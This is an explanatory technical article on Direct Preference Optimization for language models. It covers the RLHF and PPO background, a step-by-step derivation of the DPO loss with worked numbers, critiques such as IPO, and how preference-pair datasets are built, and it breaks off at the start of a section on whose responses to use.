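# Direct Preference Optimization: training language models on preference pairs, and its reported gains in output quality and reasoning

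## Preference training before DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure OpenAI had used to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. Developers apply DPO after a model has learned from large amounts of text, usually to make its answers more helpful or safer. With suitable pairs, they also use it to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. DPO keeps RLHF's goal and most of its vocabulary.

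### Probabilities and imitation

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these next-token probabilities. In the notation of Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*:

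π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is the product of these, 0.09. Such products shrink quickly (200 tokens at 0.8 each come to about 4 × 10⁻²⁰), so software adds logarithms instead. The three-token response has a log-probability of −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. Preference training uses these sums throughout. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities, whatever their quality.

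Pre-training sets a language model's probabilities by training it to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on a much smaller set of prompts and example responses to raise the log-probability of each example response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that SFT for InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3, used about 13,000 training prompts, with demonstrations from hired labelers.

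SFT trains a model to imitate every demonstration, including the bad ones. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) also pointed out that its objective doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym.

### From comparisons to a score

Many people can tell which of two summaries of a legal judgment is better, even if they could not write a good one themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) based a training method on such comparisons, for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this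 feedback. The team also found that in some domains people could compare clips more easily than they could score them numerically.

Comparing two long answers takes time, but Zeng and colleagues note that demonstrations usually cost more to obtain than preference data. The cost advantage of preference data shrinks when judging the answers requires expertise, as with proofs, which annotators must be able to follow before they can rank them.

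The first step of RLHF after SFT is collecting preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Stiennon and colleagues drew candidate summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the original human-written summaries. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The resulting labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and OpenAI researchers comparing summaries for the 2020 summarization project agreed 73% of the time.

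The next step fits a reward model to the pairs. This is a separate network, typically a copy of the SFT model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a single number, the reward r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns two such numbers into a prediction about which response a person will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

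Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. The prediction is 50% with no gap, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate how likely each is to win.

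Training minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the pairs. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly with a gap of 1 has a loss of 0.31. If the model ranks the pair incorrectly by the same gap, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

The formula makes assumptions about raters that do not quite hold. It implies that they almost never choose the worse response when the gap is wide, but real raters make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues adjusted for this by assuming a 10% chance of a random answer. The formula also requires preferences to fit on a single scale, which a group's preferences may not. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three raters, each perfectly consistent, who rank three answers differently. Two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to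 the first, so no assignment of scores can reproduce the group's preferences.

The approximation worked reasonably well in practice. In a cross-validation test, InstructGPT-style reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and other labelers' choices 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which labelers agreed with each other.

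### Maximising the reward without drifting away

With a reward model in hand, the last step trains the policy to write responses that score well. The objective, which DPO later inherited, is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E is over prompts x from a dataset and responses y sampled from the policy. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and equals the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. If a response is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the log ratio is about 3, so with β = 0.1 the response's reward falls by about 0.3.

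Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters because a reward model is only an estimate. It can give high scores to poor text that differs greatly from its training data, and optimising for reward tends to produce such text.

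Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly, because the responses come from sampling discrete tokens and that step has no derivative. OpenAI's teams used a reinforcement learning algorithm instead, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had developed on simulated robots and Atari games. One round on a language model goes as follows:

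1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the KL penalty comes off the score.
3. A further network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward to expect from that point on. Comparing the reward that arrives with these estimates gives each token an advantage, positive if things went better than expected.
4. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

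PPO's contribution is to limit the fourth step. The algorithm tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the policy sampled it. With the usual setting of 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% does not improve the training objective any further. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Training with the limit averaged 0.82, while training with neither the limit nor a KL penalty averaged −0.39. The tests used tiny networks, so the figures do not carry over to language models, though overly large updates are a risk there too.

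The full pipeline worked well enough that other researchers adopted it. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### What the pipeline cost

PPO's most obvious resource demand was memory. A run involves four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. PPO trains both the policy and the value model, which takes considerably more memory than running frozen networks. In the summarisation project, the policy, reward model and value model were all the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, both to save compute and because full-size reward models had been unstable to train.

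Sampling also slowed PPO. SFT uses text that already exists, whereas PPO requires the policy to generate new responses, token by token, before every update. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this generation step as a frequent bottleneck, and the team set aside separate processors for it. Its 8-billion-parameter reward model took 9 hours to train on eight GPUs, while the final reinforcement learning run at the same size took 65 hours on the same number. The run for the 405-billion-parameter model took 46 hours on 256 GPUs.

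PPO added relatively little computation for a company that had already paid for pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the PPO stage for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, about twelve times as much as SFT but under 2% of what GPT-3's pre-training had used. Getting a run to work at all was the greater difficulty. PPO training made InstructGPT worse on several public benchmarks, so the team had to mix pre-training text back into the updates to limit the damage, which added another coefficient to tune.

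The implementation notes in *Tulu 3* convey how fussy the procedure remained even in 2024:

- Dropout, the common practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training, has to be disabled. Otherwise the probabilities computed at sampling time and at learning time can differ so much that PPO's brake cancels the entire update.
- A response that hits the length limit without finishing gets a penalty of −10.
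- The starting point of the value model affected the results, and a general-purpose reward model turned out to be the best one.
- For the 70-billion-parameter model, a higher learning rate sent the KL divergence soaring early on and pulled down average scores.
- Lowering β let the policy drift further, which usually hurt its average across benchmarks.

Large laboratories could manage this trial and error, but it put others off. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce the pipeline openly, and that most models described as "aligned" had only been through SFT.

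### Two later simplifications: RLVR and GRPO

Reinforcement learning has since become simpler, partly because a program can replace the reward model. *Tulu 3* named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. In *Tulu 3*, a correct response received a reward of 10 and any other response received 0, and the KL penalty still applied. This method removes errors from the reward model, but it only works where a program can check the result. Zeng and colleagues call it fundamental to training strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1.

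Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same question, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others each get −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. GRPO saves memory but requires more sampling. The DeepSeekMath run drew 64 responses per question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO does. GRPO is easy to combine with rewards computed by a program.

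Much of this work measures progress on three sets of mathematics problems:

- GSM8K tests grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, wrote it to be solvable by a bright middle-school student.
- MATH tests competition-level problems and is considerably harder.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, tests strong high-school students on contest problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

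GSM8K had little room left by late 2024. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 93.5% on it before its RLVR stage and 93.5% after.

DPO came before both RLVR and GRPO, and its aim was more radical than either. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to pursue the same KL-constrained objective from the same kind of preference pairs by minimizing a single loss on a fixed set of pairs. This would remove the need for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, and therefore for a value model and sampling during training.

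## How the DPO loss is derived and what it optimises

In RLHF, the reward model and the policy are trained one after the other, but they are closely tied mathematically. For any reward, there is a formula for the policy that maximises the KL-constrained objective. Solving that formula for the reward gives a reward for which a particular policy is the best one. Rafailov and colleagues used this second form to rewrite the reward model's training loss as a loss on the policy. Their derivation has four steps and needs little beyond logarithms and the Bradley–Terry formula.

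### Step 1: the best policy for a given reward

Because the KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses, both parts of the RLHF objective fit inside one expectation:

maximise E[r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

minimise E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)))]

The denominator is the response's reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If these products added up to 1 over all responses, the whole expression would be the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution they define. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy would be that distribution.

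The products generally don't add up to 1. Dividing each one by their total fixes that, and it changes the objective only by a constant that does not depend on the policy. This total is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β), summed over every possible response y

The best policy is therefore

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues took the formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues show that it also appears in models of human choice, where the penalty can represent a person's limited capacity to process information.

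Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and β = 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Best policy | Log ratio, best policy to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.22 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.33 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 3.78, and dividing each entry by Z gives the fifth. Response B has the highest reward and nearly doubles in probability, but A still has more than a third of the total because it was the most likely response under the reference model.

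This policy is the best compromise between high reward and staying close to the reference model. It has an expected reward of 1.53 and a KL penalty of 0.21, for a score of 1.33. The reference model itself scores 1.10. Always answering B scores 0.80, with a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.20. At β = 10 the best policy stays close to the reference, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, while at β = 0.1 it gives B a probability above 99.9%.

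### Step 2: the reward in terms of the policy

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The last column of the table shows the first term. B's log ratio is 1.00 higher than A's, and A's is 1.00 higher than C's, the same as the gaps between their rewards. Each log ratio is lower than the true reward by 1.33, which is log Z.

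Z is easy to compute for three responses, but nobody can compute it for a real language model, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. Zeng and colleagues give the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token responses, and each would need its own probability and reward.

Z(x) is the average of exp(r / β) over the reference model's responses, and estimating it from a small sample can be unreliable. With β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's contribution by about 22,000. A few rare, high-reward responses can therefore dominate the average, and a small sample will probably miss them.

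### Step 3: a pair removes Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the gap between two rewards. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtracting one from the other removes it:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log[π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log[π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)])

The remaining terms in the formula are all probabilities that a language model can calculate for a given text. Z cancels only because both answers respond to the same prompt. If the answers were to different prompts, their Z values would differ and would not cancel.

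### Step 4: the loss

The optimal policy π* is still unknown, so DPO puts the policy in training, π, in its place and adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)])

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The quantity β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward of response y. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, so the loss is −log σ(margin). This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's output.

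DPO trains a reward model, which is the policy itself measured against the reference model. Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook, that people often misunderstand this.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li et al., 2026) describes this loss as ordinary logistic classification. The input is a prompt with two responses, the label records which one the annotator preferred, and σ(margin) is the predicted probability of that label. The loss has no KL term. The KL constraint enters only through the reference probabilities, which is why *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) calls it implicit.

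### One pair in numbers

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −48, making the rejected response about seven times as likely. At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both log ratios are zero, the margin is zero, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Every pair in the dataset starts at this loss, whichever response is more likely under the reference model.

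After some training, the policy's log-probabilities are −49 and −51. With β = 0.1:

- The chosen response's log ratio is −49 − (−50) = 1, so its implicit reward is 0.1.
- The rejected response's log ratio is −51 − (−48) = −3, so its implicit reward is −0.3.
- The margin is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4.
- The predicted probability of the label is σ(0.4) = 0.60, and the loss is −log 0.60 = 0.51.

With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.4 means that the odds of the policy writing the chosen response rather than the rejected one have grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. When β is low, even large changes in probability change the loss only modestly.

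The margin can also be positive while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. If the reference log-probabilities had been −50 for the chosen response and −40 for the rejected one, and the policy had moved them to −49 and −43, the margin would again be 0.4, but the rejected response would still be about 400 times as likely. Wills and colleagues make the general point that the classifier compares changes relative to the reference model, so a change in the right direction may leave the original order intact. The margin doesn't fix either probability, so it can grow while the chosen response becomes less likely.

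### What each update does

The gradient shows how a training step changes the policy. For one pair it is

−β × σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) × [∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the network's parameters. Training moves against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign in front.

The bracket gives the direction of the update. Its first term raises the log-probability of the chosen response, and its second lowers that of the rejected one. The reference model is frozen, so its gradient is zero and it does not appear in the bracket. The factor β scales the whole step.

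The middle factor is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to σ(−margin). It measures how wrong the implicit reward is about the pair. At the start of training the weight is 0.5 for every pair. In the worked example it has dropped to 0.40. A pair with a margin of 4 gets a weight of only 0.02, while a pair that the policy ranks the wrong way round by the same amount gets 0.98. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. (The appendix to the DPO paper prints this weight with the two rewards swapped, which would put the emphasis on pairs already ranked correctly. The version in the paper's main text is the right one.)

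Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, an older method that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weighting. In the two Reddit summaries they print, the resulting model wrote a few words at most and then repeated "when" over and over. They found its summarisation and dialogue outputs generally meaningless, so they kept the method only for a simpler task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment.

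The DPO paper's explanation is that nothing limits how far the unweighted method pushes probabilities down. A log-probability has no lower bound, so making a rejected response less likely always improves the objective, even after the model has stopped writing sensible text. DPO's weight slows this push by shrinking as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows. The weight is also the only part of the gradient that contains the reference model. Removing it therefore removes the reference model too, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of concentrating on difficult pairs from the benefit of having a reference model.

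### What Theorem 1 proves

A reward model can assign any score to any response. DPO's implicit reward is more constrained because it is computed from two probability distributions that each add up to 1. For instance, it cannot be positive for every response, since the policy cannot make every response more likely than the reference model does. Even so, DPO can fit any preferences that an ordinary reward model can.

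Theorem 1 of the DPO paper rules this out. It treats two rewards as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one question, for example, produces an equivalent reward. Two lemmas show that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences under Bradley–Terry and have the same optimal policy under the KL-constrained objective, so it does not matter which one is used. The theorem states that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π / π_ref), for some policy π, and a further proposition shows that each class contains only one.

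The proof subtracts β log Z(x) from the original reward. This term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward stays in the same class. It equals β log(π* / π_ref) by the formula in step 2. In the three-response example, subtracting 1.33 turns the rewards 1, 2 and 0 into −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33, which are the log ratios in the table. The theorem requires β to be positive and the reference model to give every response a probability above zero.

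This proves that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it. Showing that minimising the DPO loss yields the policy that maximises the RLHF objective requires further assumptions about the policy, the preferences and the data.

The closed form in step 1 is the best choice among all possible distributions over responses. A neural network of fixed size can represent only some of them, and changing its answer to one prompt also changes its answers to others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO can fail with such a restricted policy, even with unlimited Bradley–Terry data and exact optimisation.

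Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when real preferences violate the Bradley–Terry assumption, as long as some finite reward fits the preferences best. At this level of theory, RLHF therefore has no advantage over DPO when the assumption fails, because both methods fit the same imperfect scores.

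Those scores can be wrong in ways that a larger model will not fix. Wills and colleagues work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a preference and the probability of its opposite. Under Bradley–Terry, log-odds must add up along a chain of comparisons. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C 84% of the time. If the true figure is also 70%, no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences, even though people rank the responses consistently. The mismatch is larger when preferences run in a circle, like those of the three raters described earlier.

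With enough labels for each kind of comparison, the loss is lowest when σ(margin) matches the true preference probabilities. Wills and colleagues also bound how much accuracy is lost when training falls short of this. They define accuracy as how often the policy has shifted towards the response people prefer, relative to the reference model. If the average loss is 0.005 above the lowest value any predictor could achieve, accuracy is at most 10 percentage points below its maximum. They caution that high accuracy by this measure doesn't establish that the policy writes better responses.

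### When preferences are nearly certain

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised the main objection to the derivation. Suppose everyone prefers response A to response B. Bradley–Terry can give this preference a probability of exactly 1 only if the gap between the two rewards is infinite. With an infinite gap, the formula for the optimal policy gives B a probability of zero for any finite value of β, so β no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model.

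The problem arises even when preferences are not certain, because log-odds rise steeply as a probability approaches 100%. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. A small increase in a near-unanimous preference can therefore justify a larger move away from the reference model than a much bigger increase in an evenly split one.

Small datasets make preferences look more certain than they are. If people prefer A to B 80% of the time, three annotators will all choose A in about half of cases (0.8³ = 0.51), and the data will then show a preference of 100%. Many datasets contain just one label per pair, so every observed preference is either 0% or 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that DPO pushes a response that never wins a comparison towards zero probability, and that this will be common when there are many possible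 responses and the dataset is small.

The weight σ(−margin) in the gradient approaches zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, so if the labels always prefer the same response, each update widens the margin. Changing β changes how quickly the margin grows, but no value of β makes it stop at a finite margin.

RLHF has the same flaw in principle, since it uses the same preference model. In practice, according to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, its reward model provides some protection. Developers regularise reward models, and these networks never output infinite scores, so the policy step works with finite gaps and its KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes restoring it by first training an explicit reward model, then training the policy so that its implicit reward gaps match that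 model's.

### Identity Preference Optimization

To remedy this, the DeepMind team proposed a new loss. They began with a general objective that maximises some increasing function of the preference probability, minus the KL penalty. When Bradley–Terry holds, choosing log-odds as the function gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. But log-odds can grow without limit and overwhelm any penalty, so the team used the preference probability itself, which can never exceed 1. This amounts to choosing the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged and gives Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) its name.

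Following the same route as DPO, they arrived at a loss that also needs only a fixed set of pairs. In Lambert's notation it is

(log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] − 1 / (2β))²

The first two terms are the gap between the log ratios, before multiplication by β. IPO trains this gap towards a fixed target of 1 / (2β), which is 5 when β = 0.1. The pair in the worked example has a gap of 4, so its IPO loss is (4 − 5)² = 1, down from 25 at the start. If the gap grew to 6, the loss would return to 1 and the next IPO update would reduce the gap, whereas DPO would keep widening it.

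When the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and the first is always preferred, IPO's best policy gives the first response a probability of 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. DPO's best policy gives it a probability of 1 at all three values of β.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with three possible responses and three observed preferences: A over B, B over C and A over C. They trained for 18,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. DPO learned to always choose A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

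### What can be said for DPO

The objection is mathematically correct, but it describes where training would end if it continued indefinitely. With β = 0.1, reaching a margin of 5 requires a gap of 50 between the log ratios, and by then the weight on the pair is below 0.01. A short run with a small learning rate may stop long before that. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit the damage. But if early stopping keeps the policy near the reference model, then the number of steps and the learning rate set the distance as much as β does. Lambert writes that β sets DPO's KL distance explicitly, which can only be true when the data have a finite best solution and training reaches it.

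The DPO loss often has a finite solution on human preference data, because labelers often disagree and a large dataset will contain similar pairs with opposite labels. A policy that treats similar pairs alike cannot satisfy both labels, which limits its margins. If the policy instead memorises individual pairs, it can fit both labels and keep increasing its margins, so repeated passes over a small dataset are riskier.

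Developers can also adjust the loss to account for disagreement. Conservative DPO, as Lambert describes it, assumes that some fraction of the labels are wrong and softens the target to match. If that fraction is 10%, the ideal margin for a pair with one label is log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2, and a larger margin increases the loss.

The evidence that IPO works better on language models is also weaker than the argument for it. Its original experiments had at most four possible responses, and the team left tests on language models to future work. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models with DPO and IPO on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, then tested them on GSM8K, MATH and HellaSwag, which tests commonsense sentence completion. Scores fell significantly after both methods, but held steady with the paper's own method, which adds a separate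 penalty for drifting from the reference model. The dialogue data had little to do with the tests, so the experiment measured lost skills rather than success at following preferences. Still, IPO's bounded target for each training pair evidently did not protect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Some later theorists blame the KL penalty itself. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting, but that a large β keeps the policy too close to the reference model to make full use of the data. It recommends a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely adds only 6.9 to the quantity being averaged under KL, but on the order of 1,000 under chi-squared. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*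 (2026) credits this approach with a guarantee that standard DPO lacks, which requires the training data to cover the responses of only one good policy instead of every policy that training might consider.

The objection applies most directly to mathematics. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) observes that when one solution is correct and the other is wrong, the preference really is certain, so the Bradley–Terry gap is infinite. More labels would not limit the gap, because a reliable checker will mark the same solution correct every time. The two solutions also tend to share many tokens, so pushing the wrong solution's probability towards zero can suppress steps that correct solutions need.

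## Building the preference pairs

DPO learns about preferences only from its fixed set of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues published the method in May 2023, and Lambert recalls that it took people until about the fall of that year to find data and settings that worked.

### From a prompt to a pair

In most recipes, developers choose prompts, sample several responses to each, score them, pick a pair, and filter the results. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example. For each prompt, the developers sampled four responses from their own SFT model, and a larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. When several responses shared the top or bottom score, the developers drew one chosen response and up to two rejected ones at random. To limit length bias, they then dropped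 every pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the Moon changes shape", and a judge rates four responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness:

| Response | Content | Ratings | Mean | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, with a lamp-and-ball demonstration | 5, 5, 4, 5 | 4.75 | 180 |
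| B | Correct but a little dry | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.50 | 150 |
| C | Mostly correct, full of technical terms | 3, 2, 4, 4 | 3.25 | 140 |
| D | Blames the Earth's shadow, which is wrong | 2, 4, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 60 |

The selection rule decides what the model learns from these four texts:

| Rule | Pairs selected | Left after the 1.5 length filter |
|---|---|---|
| Highest over lowest | A over D | None |
| Highest over a random lower one | A over B, C or D | A over B or C; none if the draw is D |
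| Every combination | All six | A over B, A over C, B over C |
| Every combination at least 1 point apart | All except A over B | A over C, B over C |

The pair with the clearest contrast, A over D, fails the length filter because D is so short. A random draw may select A over B, but the judge scored A only a quarter of a point higher. C over D has a wide enough score gap, but the preferred answer is full of jargon even though it is meant for a child.

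*Tulu 3* used the second rule, without such a length filter. The choice between the first two rules may matter little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which both gave similar results on several tasks.

Other filters use a model's scores. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removes pairs in which the rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps pairs with a small gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, treating these as the hard cases from which a model can learn the most. Models trained on the selected subset beat models trained on the full set in 88% of the paper's comparisons. But a small gap can also mean that a pair is mislabeled, and the implicit reward alone isn't enough to distinguish these pairs from hard ones.

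### Human and AI labels

The first widely used open preference sets came from human annotators, and most were small. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists 118,263 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 92,858 in OpenAI's summarisation data, but fewer than 20,000 in each of the three other human-labelled sets it compares. The UltraFeedback dataset used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. It has 63,967 prompts, each with responses from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which yields about 340,000 pairs.

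To reduce erratic scoring, the team had GPT-4 rate the same four aspects as in the Moon example, follow written criteria for each score from 1 to 5, and explain each rating. GPT-4 also rated all four responses to a prompt together, so that one standard applied to them all. The pool included large and small models from the same families, which made it harder to mistake a family's writing style for quality.

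To see whether these labels matched human preferences, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four human-labelled datasets. Its choices matched the human ones 66.8% of the time on average. Adding training data from three of those datasets raised this to 71.0%, but nearly all of the improvement was on those three. On the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. The model apparently learned what those particular raters liked and little that applied to others.

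The choice among strong judges seems to matter even less. *Tulu 3* compared five judge models by having each label the same 10,000 prompts and responses, then training on each set of labels. Average benchmark scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with GPT-4o. But most of these benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following, so they would do little to show whether a judge's taste in prose differs from people's.

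Some preference pairs can be built without a judge. To teach precise instruction-following, *Tulu 3* took prompts with explicit constraints and used GPT-4o to relax one constraint in each. It then used a response to the relaxed prompt as the rejected response to the original, because that response broke the missing constraint. Nearly 20,000 such pairs significantly improved scores on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey checkable instructions. Pairs aimed at mathematics and code, which came from the usual pipeline, did not improve scores on their target benchmarks and slightly lowered the average.

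### Prompts and dataset size

Adding unique prompts helps more than adding pairs per prompt. The *Tulu 3* team found clear gains as they added unique prompts. When they expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by forming extra combinations of the same responses, average performance barely changed, and scores on GSM8K and two other benchmarks fell slightly. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much smaller test, where 325 pairs from 65 sonnet prompts gave no improvement over SFT but 65 pairs from unseen prompts gave a tiny one.

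In the *Tulu 3* tests, prompts not used in SFT worked slightly better than prompts reused from it, though the best mix contained both. That mix had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

Many later sets are smaller. *Holistic Capability Preservation* (2025) describes a compact reasoning model trained on 23,000 pairs. Simple rules were used to select 20,000 of them, favouring pairs in which the chosen response had little repetition and the rejected one was long. People curated the other 3,000 to fix faults such as missing markers around the model's reasoning. Pan and colleagues ran their experiments on 4,603 prompts from one source and 41,633 from another, and a 2026 study of code generation, described below, used 24,248. Preference sets now typically contain about 20,000 to 300,000 pairs, with the larger ones mostly used for general-purpose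 assistants.

### Whose responses to use

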